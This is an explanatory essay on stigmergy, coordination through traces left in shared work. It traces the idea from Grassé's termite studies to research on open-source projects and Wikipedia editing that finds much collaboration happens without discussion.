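# Wikipedia and Open-Source Software as Stigmergic Collaboration

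## What is stigmergy, and why is the word used for Wikipedia and open-source software?

Stigmergy is coordination through traces, in which one contributor's change to a shared object prompts someone, possibly the same contributor a year later, to do the next piece of work. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word in 1959 to explain how termites build. Researchers have since applied it to Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit, and to open-source software, whose licences let anyone inspect, change and redistribute the code. In both cases strangers produce something large and fairly coherent, mostly without a manager assigning tasks. Both also keep a record of nearly every change, so researchers can study them more closely than most other human cases.

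### Grassé's termites

Grassé took on the old puzzle of why a colony of social insects looks superbly organised when each insect seems to follow its own agenda and pay little attention to its nestmates. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes two earlier attempts to explain this. The American entomologist William Morton Wheeler treated the colony as an organism with laws of its own, but could not say what the laws were. At the other extreme, the French biologist Etienne Rabaud held that every wasp works as if it were alone, so the "collective" nest is just individual jobs lying side by side and any cooperation is a matter of chance.

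Grassé watched termites rebuild their nests and found that the nest itself coordinates their work. When a worker meets a certain arrangement of mud, it responds with a building action. This changes the arrangement, which may then trigger a different action from that worker or any other. Grassé wrote that the worker "does not direct his work, but is guided by it", as Holland and Melhuish translate him in *Introduction to stigmergy*. The word "stigmergy" combines the Greek words for "goad" and "work".

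Termites build pillars by stigmergy, without any of them choosing the layout. They carry soil pellets that smell of a pheromone, a chemical other termites respond to, and at first they drop the pellets more or less anywhere. Eventually one heap happens to reach a critical size. Its smell then leads termites to add more pellets, which strengthen the smell, and the heap grows into a pillar. If too few termites pass by, the pheromone evaporates between visits and no pillar forms. Theraulaz and Bonabeau point out that many of the early heaps could have become pillars, so the final layout depends on accidents at the start.

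Later laboratory work showed that changing how long traces last can be enough to change what ants build. In *Les architectes de l'ombre*, Theraulaz describes experiments in which groups of 500 black garden ants built in a dish of damp sand. Pheromone on fresh pellets made the ants more likely to drop pellets at that spot and less likely to pick them up. In humid conditions the pheromone has a half-life of about twenty minutes, and the ants built many regularly spaced pillars. In dry conditions it fades sooner, and ants following the same rules built fewer pillars and much larger chambers.

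### Action, medium and trace

The most useful definition for human cases comes from *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism* (2015), by the Brussels complexity researcher Francis Heylighen. He defines stigmergy as a process in which the trace that an action leaves in a medium stimulates a later action. The medium is whatever carries the change, such as mud, a web page or a file of code, and the trace is the lasting change that others can notice. Contributors need no plan or supervisor, and they don't have to be present at the same time or know of each other. Heylighen's everyday example is a reader who spots a mistake on a Wikipedia page about a familiar topic and corrects it. Later readers then do the same to the corrected page.

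Holland and Melhuish add the physical condition that people or animals must be able to change the medium locally, and that the change must last long enough to affect later activity. This more or less rules out air and open water. A wiki meets the condition better than mud does, because a sentence stays unchanged until somebody edits it.

Some traces are the work itself. If a Wikipedia paragraph on a bridge stops at 1950, a reader who knows what happened in 1951 can see what to add. Other traces are markers added to attract work. An editor adds the tag "citation needed" so that another editor will look for a source, but the tag contains no information about the bridge. Biologists call the first kind sematectonic stigmergy and the second marker-based stigmergy. Termites use both at once, because the pellets they build with also carry scent.

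Stigmergy can also be quantitative or qualitative, depending on how the trace affects the response. In quantitative stigmergy, more of the same stimulus makes the same response more likely, as with the growing heap of pellets. In qualitative stigmergy, a different kind of stimulus triggers a different kind of action. Wikipedia has both. Each additional link to a missing article makes someone slightly more likely to write it, which is a quantitative effect. The effect is qualitative when a page blanked by a vandal prompts an editor to restore it, while a misspelt name prompts a small correction.

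Even qualitative rules can work through probabilities. Theraulaz and Bonabeau report that a paper wasp is about ten times as likely to add a cell to its comb where three walls already stand as where only two do (0.55 against 0.057). In their simulations, wasps with these probabilities built a round comb like a real one, while wasps that built at every suitable site they met produced a lobed, ragged comb. The strong preference for sites with three walls determined the comb's overall shape.

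Holland and Melhuish also describe passive stigmergy. A driver on a muddy track steers one way, but the wheels settle into ruts that earlier cars have cut, and the car goes another way, deepening the ruts. The trace changes the result of the driver's action, but not the driver's choice or effort. Similarly, a sensible change to old code can fail because of a design decision made ten years earlier.

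Heylighen (2016), in *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism II*, defines stigmergy broadly enough to cover ant trails, chemical reactions and Wikipedia edits, and treats the varieties as differences of degree along a continuum. *Social Cognition, Artefacts, and Stigmergy Revisited* (2016) calls the concept anything but simple. Almost any work on a shared document would count as stigmergic under Heylighen's definition, so calling Wikipedia stigmergic explains little. It is more informative to say how much of the coordination happens through the page and how much through talk, habit or authority.

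### What a wiki and a code repository record

On Wikipedia, a reader can edit an article and save the change, and in most cases the new version is public at once. According to *Stigmergic Coordination in Wikipedia* (Rezgui and Crowston, 2018), each article's revision history keeps nearly every past version, with its time, its editor, the size of the change, an optional flag for minor edits and an optional comment. A "diff" page compares two versions line by line, so anyone can see exactly what an editor changed. Editors with an account can also keep a watchlist, which shows recent changes to the pages they follow.

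Every article has a separate talk page, where editors propose changes, argue over sources and ask for help. An editor who dislikes a change can revert it without discussing it there, by making a new edit that undoes the earlier one. This takes seconds because the old text is still in the history, and repairing vandalism usually takes less effort than committing it.

Open-source programmers keep a project's files and their history in a repository, which is managed by a version-control program such as Git. A programmer copies the files, tries out changes on a separate branch where they don't affect anyone else's work, and records them as a commit, a set of changes with an author, a date and usually a short message. Outsiders generally cannot change the main version directly. They submit a proposed set of changes, called a patch, and a maintainer with authority over that part of the project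 accepts or rejects it. This review before acceptance is the largest practical difference from Wikipedia, where most checking happens after publication. Programmers who cannot accept a maintainer's decisions may copy the whole repository and develop it separately, which is called a fork.

The tools do not guarantee that the traces will be useful. *Work Features to Support Stigmergic Coordination in Distributed Teams* (Crowston, Howison and colleagues, 2017) describes customs that programmers have developed to keep the traces readable. Each commit should deal with one topic. Programmers should commit early and often, and nobody should "break the build", which means stopping the main version from compiling or running. Programmers complain about "code bombs", which are huge, infrequent commits that colleagues cannot follow or easily undo.

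### Three ways to coordinate

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". If nobody's work affects anybody else's, there is nothing to coordinate. In its example, three workers in a workshop need the same machine. They could manage this same dependency in different ways, such as taking turns in order of arrival, holding fixed time slots, letting a manager decide, or bidding for the machine.

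An encyclopedia article has many such dependencies. If two people rewrite the same paragraph at the same time, their edits will conflict. The introduction has to agree with the body. Each gap needs someone able to fill it, and Crowston and colleagues list ways to assign that work much like those in the workshop: a manager picks a suitable person, the first free person gets the job, people bid for it, or people choose their own tasks. Open-source programmers mostly choose their own tasks.

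As Rezgui and Crowston stress, explicit, implicit and stigmergic coordination differ in how people get their information, and people can use any of the three to manage the same dependency. Suppose that an article on a bridge lacks an account of its collapse. An editor might announce on the talk page, "I'll write the collapse section this weekend, could someone find photographs?" This is explicit coordination, which works through plans, assignments or discussion. Implicit coordination relies on shared background knowledge. Two editors who have written fifty bridge articles between them might not need to discuss the section, because both know that such articles run from design to construction to later history, and where a collapse belongs. Coordination is stigmergic when the information comes from the work itself, as when an editor comes across a bare sentence that somebody added last night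 ("The bridge collapsed in 1951") and expands it.

Organisation researchers already recognised two kinds of coordination, through discussion and through shared knowledge. Crowston and colleagues added a third, through traces left in the work itself, because the open-source programmers they studied seldom discussed coding tasks, and shared knowledge seemed too weak to make up for this. The code changes constantly, so no programmer's mental picture of it stays current, and newcomers start with no picture at all. The researchers say that traces supplement the other two kinds rather than replace them. A commit does not help someone who cannot read code, and programmers still need to talk occasionally.

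The border between stigmergy and direct communication is also blurry in practice. The comment attached to a Wikipedia edit or a software commit stays in the record with the change, like a trace, for later contributors to read. It is also a message in ordinary language from one person to others. Any count of "stigmergic" edits depends on how such comments are classified.

### Growth without meetings, plans or prices

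Elliott (2006), in *Stigmergic Collaboration*, hypothesized that if traces can replace some conversation, groups might grow far beyond the size at which everyone can talk to everyone. For Elliott, collaboration always has two components, creative output and social negotiation, by which he means working out interests, boundaries and aims. Groups of up to about 25 people can negotiate by discussion. In larger groups, the negotiations "collapse under their own weight" unless something mediates them, as the page does on a wiki. A newcomer can improve an article without getting to know any of its earlier contributors, so joining takes very little effort.

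A group of 25 people has 300 possible pairs, and a group of 25,000 has more than 312 million. No project could maintain even a small fraction of that many relationships.

The figure of 25 is less well supported than the general idea. Elliott took it from a book on virtual teams by Jessica Lipnack and Jeffrey Stamps, which gives it as a rough upper limit for groups that use no technology and two to eight as the ideal size. He offers no measurements of wikis. In his summary he writes that stigmergy "enables" collaboration in large groups, but in a later heading he makes large groups dependent on it. The stronger claim is hard to accept, because companies and armies have long used hierarchy to grow beyond 25 members, and Elliott himself allows for an "administrative" system as a mediator. He also thinks that people still discuss their work, pointing to the long discussion attached to Wikipedia's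 article on Israel, and suggests that negotiation may be essential to the community even where it is secondary in the drafting.

Elliott was concerned with the effort that talking takes. Heylighen's *Why is Open Access Development so Successful* (2007) started from economics, which usually explains who does what by plans or prices. Managers assign the work in a firm, while in a market a shortage raises the price, which attracts suppliers. Free encyclopedias and free software have no prices and little management, so by this reasoning they should be disorganized.

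Heylighen argues that people contribute because they get corrections, practice and a reputation in return, and because information costs almost nothing to copy, so people who take without giving do them no harm. The visible state of the unfinished work directs contributors to the right task. When an editor links to an article that does not exist, anyone who follows the link lands on an empty page with an invitation to write it. Thousands of such gaps exist at any time, so Wikipedia also generates a list of "most wanted articles", ordered by how many links point to each. Heylighen regards this list as a counterpart of the price mechanism because it displays demand, and whoever meets the demand can expect recognition instead of money. He suggests that it could even work better than a market, since it involves no haggling or speculation, and since a website could rank tasks by urgency, difficulty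 and required expertise, whereas a price is a single number.

Heylighen illustrates the weakness of plans with a joke. A pensioner in a park watches one worker dig holes and a second worker fill them in. The second worker explains that the system is normally very efficient, but the man who plants the trees did not turn up that day. Workers who looked at the state of the ground instead of just following the plan would have stopped.

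The comparison with prices is overstated. A price shows demand, but it also means somebody gets paid to do a dull job. An editor can ignore the top of the most-wanted list forever without penalty, and a list built from links measures what editors thought worth linking, which may differ greatly from what readers want to know. Heylighen concedes two further limits. Popular projects attract contributors and so become more popular, so an equally good rival may never get going. Most large projects also have one or a few central figures who set their general direction, such as Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating-system project. The theory therefore explains how tasks attract contributors better than it explains how a project's overall direction is set.

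### People are not termites

Heylighen grants that people are far more intelligent than insects and do communicate, but holds that open projects use essentially the same mechanism. An experiment on a solitary wasp gives a sense of how different the two cases still are. The wasp *Paralastor* builds a mud funnel over its nest in five fixed stages, and the end of each stage is the stimulus for the next. In 1978 Smith made a hole in the neck of a funnel just after the third stage. According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau, the wasp examined the damage several times and then built a second complete funnel on top of the first, because a hole is the stimulus for starting a funnel.

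A Wikipedia editor who finds a paragraph missing from an article can open the history, see who removed it, read the stated reason, and then restore the text, leave it out or complain. The choice depends on why the editor thinks it was removed. Editors also want different things. An unflattering sentence about a politician will prompt one editor to add a source and another to delete the sentence, while termites building a pillar do not disagree about where it should go. Malone and Crowston warned more generally that incentives, motivations and emotions matter far more in human systems than in other kinds.

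People also form attachments that don't depend on any particular trace. Lanamäki and Lindman (2019) followed Wikipedians who worked together on one Feature Article, Wikipedia's highest quality grade. The same people later worked together on other articles and identified themselves as a group. Someone who saw only the edits might mistake this later cooperation for independent reactions to pages.

The comparison still has some use, because a visible gap can prompt a stranger to contribute at any hour, without an invitation or a meeting. But a termite's response to a given stimulus is largely innate, so we can predict much about the nest from a good description of the mud and the scent. With people, the trace can explain where and when someone acts, but not necessarily what they do. People can also argue about the rules of building and change them, which termites cannot do.

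## How does a codebase coordinate programmers who barely talk?

In the open-source projects that Crowston and colleagues studied, programmers seldom asked each other what coding to do next, yet their pieces of code worked together. In *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams* (FLOSS means free/libre and open-source software), Bolici, Howison and Crowston (2016) looked for an explanation in the codebase, which is all the source code of a program. They used Malone and Crowston's definition of coordination as managing dependencies and divided it into four steps. A programmer notices a task, notices that it depends on other work, understands the dependency, and manages it. Their examples come from Fire and Gaim, two chat programs that volunteers wrote in the early 2000s.

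### From noticing a task to managing it

Some prompts for new work are easy to recognise. A Fire programmer with the username reallyjat saw the wrong month in the project's readme file and told a colleague, "i'll fix that". Other prompts take more expertise to recognise. When someone adds a library, a package of ready-made functions, another programmer may realise that one of the functions would make a new feature possible.

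Any change has to fit the code that already exists, the work other people are doing now, and the work they will do later. Programmers can learn a lot about the existing code from the codebase, but little about the other two. Suppose a programmer wants to change how a chat program stores the names of a user's contacts. A text search will find most of the other code that uses those names. The project's history shows who changed that code recently and might be worth asking.

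Understanding a dependency is usually harder than finding it, but programmers can run code to see what a change does, which is an advantage over most other shared work. Architects also coordinate partly through their drawings, as the researcher Lars Rune Christensen observed, but a drawing of a staircase does not fail when the design is bad. A programmer can run the altered chat program, learn within a minute that the search box no longer finds anyone, change the code and run it again. Bolici and colleagues compare this quick feedback to a discussion, and think it saves programmers from asking many questions. However, a program that works today may still crash on an input that nobody tried, and running it does not show why an earlier programmer made an odd choice.

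Even when programmers do talk, they check what they hear against the code. One Fire programmer, jtownsend, answered a proposal with "all sounds like a good idea", then looked at the code and began to doubt the part about capital letters in tags.

The last step is to manage the dependency. In Fire, gbooker was writing a feature to let users block messages from strangers. It needed a notification that did not exist yet, and gbooker committed the unfinished code with the comment that once the notification was there, "we will be good to go!!" Four hours later jtownsend committed the notification. Neither had to specify its format, because the programming language fixes most of it and code that breaks the language's rules will not compile.

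Gaim's programmers dealt with a pair of bugs less efficiently. A user called darkrain posted a patch for both without any earlier discussion. A few days later chipx86 posted a different patch for the same bugs and commented, "This looks much better". The lead developer briefly thanked chipx86 and closed the bug report. They had agreed on a solution with hardly any discussion, but two people had each written a patch.

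### Thirty-one changes and no recorded discussion

Over 25 days, gbooker and one other programmer changed Fire's code 31 times while building a system for sending files. Many of the changes fixed bugs in the new code, so each programmer's latest work presumably affected the other. The public archives contain no discussion between them, and the note that accompanied the code begins, "Way too much to describe here..."

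In *Coordination without discussion*, an earlier workshop paper, Bolici, Howison and Crowston examined 20 tasks from Fire and Gaim that several people had worked on. In 14 of them, they found no discussion between the programmers in the mailing lists, forums, bug reports or code comments. They had expected intense discussion, as most theories of software development would predict. Conway's law, a rule of thumb from 1968, holds that a program's structure mirrors that of the organisation that produces it. Later research on commercial software found that teams did better when the people whose code was connected also communicated.

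However, the archives did not include private email, chat rooms or instant messages, a serious gap in a study of people who were writing chat programs. The workshop paper argues that the programmers probably did not use these channels much, because they hardly mention them elsewhere. But they did use them sometimes, since reallyjat announced the readme correction in a chat. The researchers concede in their 2016 article that the programmers may have settled the dependencies in unarchived conversations.

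The count also depends on what qualifies as discussion. The workshop paper treats gbooker's "good to go" comment as a polite request to a colleague, so it includes the blocking feature among the six tasks with direct communication. The 2016 article uses the same comment to illustrate stigmergy. Under that reading, the number of tasks without discussion would rise from 14 to 15.

Bolici and colleagues also considered two possibilities that remain open: the programmers had nothing to coordinate, or they coordinated badly and produced poor software. They thought the first unlikely because the pieces of code had to work together. They had no data on defects to judge the second, but both programs were fairly popular for open-source software.

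Better evidence would show programmers using the code to coordinate. One of Fire's main developers told an interviewer that CVS, the project's version-control program, "was most important for most tasks". In *Transparency and Coordination in Peer Production*, Dabbish, Tsay and colleagues (2014) interviewed programmers who used GitHub, a website that hosts code repositories, and asked them to go through their last session on the site and think aloud about what they saw and did.

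The programmers Dabbish and colleagues interviewed learned much about other people's work from code, comments and past changes, often without contacting anyone. They could see well in advance that a project they relied on would change, and either adjust their own code or object. The history also helped them decide whom to approach and how. Because they knew that others were watching, they tried to write code that others could follow. The study did not measure how often any of this happened, but the interviews show that some programmers read the traces first and then decide whether they need to talk.

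### One programmer, one layer

Another, simpler reason for the lack of discussion is that most tasks involve only one programmer. *Collaboration through Open Superposition* (Howison and Crowston, 2014) develops this idea from Howison's experience as a volunteer on BibDesk, a program for managing academic references. Howison took part for more than four years and kept a journal. The other developers were volunteers too, none of them met face to face, and only about five were active throughout.

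In one task, Howison added a column that showed the journal title for articles and the conference title for conference papers, because two separate columns took up too much room on a small laptop screen. Howison told nobody about the plan until there was a patch to show, partly to avoid bothering people with simple questions about something that might never work. The patch did not sort properly, and Howison finished it after the project's founder explained how to fix it. Howison had not counted on that help. The task took about 20 hours over three days.

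To find out whether BibDesk was unusual, Howison and Crowston studied Fire and Gaim. They collected the release notes, code changes, messages and bug reports from one period between releases in each project. They sorted these records into 106 tasks, 62 in Fire and 44 in Gaim. Each task was a series of actions that led to one change in the software, its documentation or the project's website.

Only one person wrote code in about 80% of the 106 tasks. In roughly another 10%, a second person only polished the result, for instance by correcting a spelling mistake. Two or more people programmed together in less than 10%, and those tasks did not appear to be more complex than the others. The average task took less than a week, and 30 tasks consisted of a single piece of coding. The researchers found only one joint task that involved management work to synchronise two programmers.

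These figures help explain why 14 tasks had no discussion. The workshop paper used nearly the same data, and its 20 joint tasks were about a fifth of the total. Probably about half of those 20 were polishing, which left little to discuss. The share of solo work also depends on how finely the researchers divided the work into tasks. A whole release of Gaim is a joint project, even if most of its 44 tasks had one programmer each.

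Howison and Crowston call this way of working superposition, by analogy with layers of rock. Each programmer adds a small layer to a program that already works, and the layer is useful as soon as it is in place. In a chat program, one person might write the contact list and another might later add a function to search it, but users could benefit from the list before the search function existed. An aircraft can also be built in stages, but nobody can fly in it until the last stage is complete.

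Superposition is how people add to code over time, whereas modularity is how the finished code is divided into parts that programmers can change separately. A single BibDesk patch often changed several modules, because its programmer wanted a feature to work and did not much care which parts of the code it touched. Modularity can still make superposition easier, since programmers then need to understand less of the code before they change it.

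The search function depends on code that is already finished, so its programmer does not need the programmer of the contact list to be available, helpful or even still interested in the project. Under an open-source licence, contributors also cannot later withdraw the right to use what they have contributed. Programmers can therefore build highly interdependent programs while working fairly independently of each other.

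### Why volunteers put off the hard tasks

Some features need more than one small layer, and no volunteer has time to write them alone. A manager would normally divide such a feature among several people, but the volunteers in these projects mostly put it off until it became easier to write.

The best example is BibDesk's "web groups" feature, which would let users subscribe to lists of publications on the web. In June 2003 the founder wrote in an email that the feature would be very useful but that "the conditions have never quite been right". The obstacles included the lack of a suitable file format and a lack of free time. Nobody drew up a plan or divided the work. Meanwhile, other developers wrote code for grouping references and for saving searches as groups. They did this for its own sake, but the code turned out to be easy to extend. In January 2007 the founder, who by then was not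 very active in the project, unexpectedly sent in working code for web groups. "I wouldn't have tried it if so much hadn't already been solved well," the founder wrote.

BibDesk's developers never finished the 2.0 rewrite, but most of the features the founder had wanted in it also arrived in small steps. In Fire and Gaim, Howison and Crowston found 17 long-running tasks with a similar history. Typically a user asked for a feature, a core developer agreed it was a good idea, and nothing happened for months until one programmer wrote it quickly. In one case the request came in March 2003, and in October a developer noticed that an option added for another purpose had made the feature possible. New outside libraries could make several postponed features practical at once.

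Invented numbers help explain why a volunteer would rather wait than find a partner. Suppose a programmer has a free weekend and could spend it on something else worth a guaranteed 5. A new feature would be worth 10, with a 0.9 chance of finishing the code in time and a 0.9 chance that the finished code will be as useful as expected. The feature's expected value is 10 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which is more than 5, so the programmer writes it.

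Now suppose the feature also needs a component from a colleague who finishes such jobs half the time. The expected value falls to 8.1 × 0.5 = 4.05, so the programmer spends the weekend on the other thing. The colleague may be busy rather than lazy, since volunteers have jobs and families, and Howison felt no right to ask for their time. At these odds, joint work is the better choice only if the feature is worth more than about 12.3. Each additional partner lowers the odds, as does the risk that two pieces written at the same time will not fit together.

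Deferring the feature takes no time, so the programmer gets the 5 now and can look at the code again next year. If someone has added the missing component by then for their own reasons, the feature's expected value is back to 8.1. People also write code to learn or because they enjoy it, and they get that benefit even if the feature never works. If the programmer values the learning at 1, the joint project is worth 5.05, slightly more than the alternative.

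Planning web groups in 2003 would have meant foreseeing each step and finding somebody able, willing and free to do it at the right time. The developers avoided that search by using the program and noticing what they could add next. But they waited three and a half years, and they could not have known in advance that the wait would end. Howison and Crowston accept that some tasks never become easier. Their sample from Fire and Gaim cannot show how common such tasks are, because it contains only tasks that somebody eventually completed.

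### Work that is not in the code yet

A codebase mainly records finished work. While Howison was spending most of those 20 hours on the new column, another BibDesk developer could have been writing the same column without either of them knowing. Contributors do unintentionally submit separate patches for the same purpose, and Li, Yu and colleagues studied these duplicate pull requests in *Redundancy, Context, and Preference* (2020). (A pull request is a patch submitted for review on a site such as GitHub.) Duplicates also waste reviewers' time. According to *Automatic Patch Linkage Detection in Code Review* (2021), an average of 2.5 reviewers had joined the discussion and written 5.2 comments before anyone identified the duplicate.

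Working for the same company does not solve the problem. *ConE* (Maddila, Nagappan and colleagues, 2021) studied six large repositories at Microsoft, each with at least 1,000 new pull requests a month. Files edited in two or more open pull requests at once were more likely to introduce bugs. This may be partly because complicated, busy files attract both overlapping edits and bugs. Developers could already subscribe to notices about each other's pull requests, but the important ones were hard to find among so many.

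Maddila and colleagues built a service that looks for unusual overlaps between open pull requests and warns the developers involved. It checked 26,000 pull requests and issued only 775 warnings, and developers rated more than 70% of them as useful. The overlaps were visible in the system, but developers had been missing them because nobody could read everything in it.

Plans are harder to see than unfinished work. Programmers can make some of them visible by writing a test for a feature that does not exist yet. The test fails until somebody builds the feature, so anyone who runs the tests can see what is missing. This works for a feature that someone can specify precisely, but it helps less with a vague intention to redesign much of the program.

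Programmers also need enough shared background to interpret what they find. When Howison first downloaded BibDesk's code, it would not compile, because the default settings put some libraries in a different place from the one the developers now used. The code worked on the developers' own computers, so they did not know newcomers had a problem. Howison kept at it, partly because he was also studying BibDesk for research, and after finding the cause he wrote a script that fixed it. A newcomer with less reason to persist might have given up, leaving the developers no trace to learn from.

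BibDesk, Fire and Gaim were small volunteer projects without deadlines, conditions that favour superposition. Howison and Crowston contrast them with Apple's work on its Safari browser. Apple based Safari on KHTML, open-source code for displaying web pages, but worked in secret and wanted to release the browser quickly, so it could not wait for difficult features to become easy. When Apple published its changes, the KHTML developers, one of whom complained of "periodical code bombs", could not easily merge them because the changes were so large and Apple's version had split from KHTML so long before.

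A later study, *Does Superposition Influence the Success of FLOSS Projects* (2019), tested the theory on more than 6,500 GitHub projects. It reports that success rose with superposition up to a certain degree of layering, then fell. Superposition made less difference in projects owned by organisations than in those owned by individuals, and success peaked at a lower degree of layering.

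## How much of Wikipedia is written without discussion?

In the two Wikipedia articles that researchers have analysed most closely, most edits came from people who had never replied on the talk page to whoever last changed the same line. Wikipedia's editors might be expected to talk more than Fire's programmers did, because their mistakes are harder to notice. A programmer who misreads a colleague's code often finds out quickly because the program stops working, whereas a Wikipedia article still loads when one of its paragraphs contradicts the introduction.

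### Who last changed this line?

Rezgui and Crowston chose the articles "Abraham Lincoln", which Wikipedians had rated Good, and "Business", which they had rated C, meaning that it still lacked important content. The researchers linked two editors only when one changed a line (roughly a paragraph in Wikipedia's markup) that the other had last changed. Linking everyone who edited the same article would have connected people who worked on unrelated sections.

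Suppose Ben changes a paragraph that Ann changed last. Each time he does this, it adds a link from him to her. The researchers built a similar network of replies on the talk page. If Ben had ever replied to Ann there, they removed all his editing links to her. They treated the remaining links as possible cases of stigmergy. They ignored bots but counted editors who returned to their own lines.

In "Abraham Lincoln", 16,065 of 19,534 links remained, or 82%. In "Business", 5,209 of 5,248 remained, or 99%.

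Many of these links involved vandalism or its repair, which people have little reason to discuss. To separate them, Rezgui and Crowston used ORES, an automatic service that estimates whether an edit is damaging, and the flag editors use to mark their own changes as minor. The table sorts the links by the second edit in each pair.

| Second edit | "Lincoln", never replied | "Lincoln", had replied | "Business", never replied |
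|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism | 3,150 (20%) | 51 (1%) | 2,088 (40%) |
| Substantive repair of vandalism | 2,443 (15%) | 13 (under 1%) | 1,437 (28%) |
| Minor fix | 3,669 (23%) | 967 (28%) | 690 (13%) |
| Substantive edit after a minor one | 2,156 (13%) | 369 (11%) | 324 (6%) |
| Substantive edit after a substantive one | 4,674 (29%) | 2,069 (60%) | 670 (13%) |

Vandalism and its repair make up about a third of the undiscussed links in "Abraham Lincoln" and two thirds in "Business". The true shares may be higher, because repairs that editors flagged as minor are counted as minor fixes. Without vandalism and its repair, the undiscussed share falls from 82% to 76% in "Abraham Lincoln" and is still 98% in "Business".

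The last row shows the closest cooperation, in which two editors make substantial changes to the same paragraph, one after the other. For "Abraham Lincoln", this accounts for 60% of the links between editors who had talked and 29% of the links between editors who hadn't. But links between editors who hadn't talked are so much more common that they still make up 69% of the closest cooperation on that article.

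Most of the undiscussed links were one-off encounters. Only 112 of the article's 4,600 editors were involved in links between editors who had talked. These pairs averaged about eleven links each, compared with 1.2 for pairs without a reply. Someone who fixes one sentence and never returns has little reason to start a conversation, but people who edit each other's paragraphs for years will probably exchange a comment at some point, even if it has nothing to do with most of their edits.

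### What silence can hide

If Ben once replied to Ann about a photograph, the rule removes all his editing links to her, including those from before the reply. Rezgui, Crowston and Jullien (2018) relaxed this rule in an unpublished follow-up, *Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles*, by restoring links from edits Ben made before his first reply to Ann. The undiscussed share then rose to 87% in "Abraham Lincoln" and 100% in "Business".

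Other errors make the undiscussed share too high. Ben might read a long argument on the talk page, accept its outcome and edit the article without posting anything. He might announce his plan there without replying to Ann, or write to her on her personal talk page. The method would count all these edits as undiscussed.

Ben and Ann may also both know how Wikipedia biographies are usually structured, in which case they are coordinating implicitly. Rezgui and Crowston acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from stigmergy. They also suggest that reading the talk page without commenting is a form of stigmergy, since comments are traces too. This definition is too broad, because if Ben carries out a plan that other people agreed on in discussion, the discussion has coordinated his work, whether or not he took part.

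Finally, a link shows only that Ben's edit came after Ann's, and he might have made it even without hers. The 82% therefore measures how often people changed each other's text without a recorded reply between them, and stigmergy is one of several possible explanations.

### What editors talk about

*Talk before you type* (Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2007) found that editors used talk pages especially to plan edits and enforce Wikipedia's guidelines. In *Coordination and Efficiency in Decentralized Collaboration* (2015), Romero, Huttenlocher and Kleinberg sorted 100 randomly chosen talk-page sections from before May 2007. Sixteen asked for sources, 14 justified a change to the text, 13 suggested adding something and 12 disputed a claim. Only six had nothing to do with editing the article.

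Later talk pages contain more general conversation. *Do We All Talk Before We Type?* (Bipat, McDonald and Zachry, 2018) quotes a post that describes a Florida water agency without proposing any edit. A reply on a talk page is therefore weak evidence that two people coordinated their work.

Editors talk most about articles that are controversial or have many editors. According to *Value production in a collaborative environment* (2012), the length of an English talk page is more closely related to how controversial the article is (a correlation of 0.54) than to how often people edit it. Romero and colleagues counted the talk edits made by people who had edited both an article and its talk page, up to the group's hundredth edit to the article. The median was 7 talk edits for articles that had few such editors and eventually grew long, 32 for articles that had many and grew long, and 37 for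 articles that had many and stayed short. The number of editors therefore mattered far more than the article's length.

The amount of recorded discussion also varies between languages. Bipat and colleagues compared articles on the same 16 topics and found about 35 talk edits for every 100 article edits in English, 12 in French and 6 in Spanish. The comparison does not show whether the French and Spanish articles were as good. The findings from "Abraham Lincoln" and "Business" may not apply outside English Wikipedia.

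Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* that edits to English Wikipedia's talk pages have fallen by 45% since their peak around 2007, compared with 55% for article edits. But the number of people who edit talk pages in a given month has fallen by 75%, so those who remain make more talk edits on average.

### Silence first, discussion later

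Rezgui, Crowston and Jullien tracked six articles over time, excluding vandalism and repairs. Two were Featured Articles ("Ant" and "Augustine of Canterbury"), two were rated Good ("Abraham Lincoln" and "Glass fiber") and two were rated C ("Alphabet Song" and "Business"). All six first grew without discussion. In the higher-rated articles, editing among people who had talked to each other then became more common, and later editing declined both with and without discussion. "Glass fiber" became a Good article with only a little discussion. The C articles had almost no discussion at any stage.

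Part of this pattern comes from the method. In the relaxed version, a link counts as discussed only if the reply came before the edit. Few editors have replied to each other in an article's first months, so many early edits would count as undiscussed whatever the editors' habits were.

A simple model by Romero and colleagues gives an independent reason to expect editors to work without discussion at first. An article has a fixed number of parts, and each part needs one contribution. Each editor has time for two actions, and can either contribute to two parts chosen at random or use the first action to find out from other editors what is missing and the second to fill that gap. In the harsher version, contributing to a finished part undoes it, as in an edit war.

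When the article is empty, the silent editor completes two parts and the talker only one. If a fraction *f* of the parts is finished, a random contribution adds a part with probability 1 − *f* and destroys one with probability *f*, so two contributions add about 2(1 − 2*f*) parts on average. The talker still adds one, so talking is better once *f* is above a quarter. If clashes waste effort but destroy nothing, the silent editor adds about 2(1 − *f*) parts, and talking is better once the article is half finished.

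However, editors in the model can learn what an article needs only by talking, so silent editors work without that information. Real editors can look at the article and see which sections are missing. The model fits better when editors cannot tell from the text what to do next, for example when they must decide how much of a biography of Lincoln should be about slavery.

### Does talking make articles better?

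Rezgui and Crowston also compared 17 Featured, 21 Good and 23 C-rated articles. The higher-rated articles had more edits of every kind. Substantive cooperation among editors who had talked was especially common in these articles, while the C-rated articles had little editing linked to discussion. This is weak evidence that talk improves quality, because a heavily edited article gives people more chances both to improve it and to talk.

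Romero and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by comparing Featured Articles with others that had a similar number of edits from the same period. The Featured Articles still had more discussion. But the attempt to win Featured status might have caused the extra discussion, since reviewers ask for changes and editors have to respond.

In *Effects of stigmergic and explicit coordination on Wikipedia article quality* (2020), Crowston and Rezgui tested whether the edits made in one year predicted an article's quality at the start of the next. They used 296 yearly observations from 23 articles and measured quality with ORES, which scored it on a five-point scale. This time they counted an edit as discussed if the same person also edited the talk page in the same session. A session ended after a twelve-hour break.

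Doubling the number of undiscussed minor edits predicted a quality gain of about 0.25 points, compared with about 0.14 for undiscussed major edits and about 0.08 for discussed major edits. Sessions that consisted only of talk had no detectable effect. The researchers conclude that stigmergic edits predict quality better than discussed ones.

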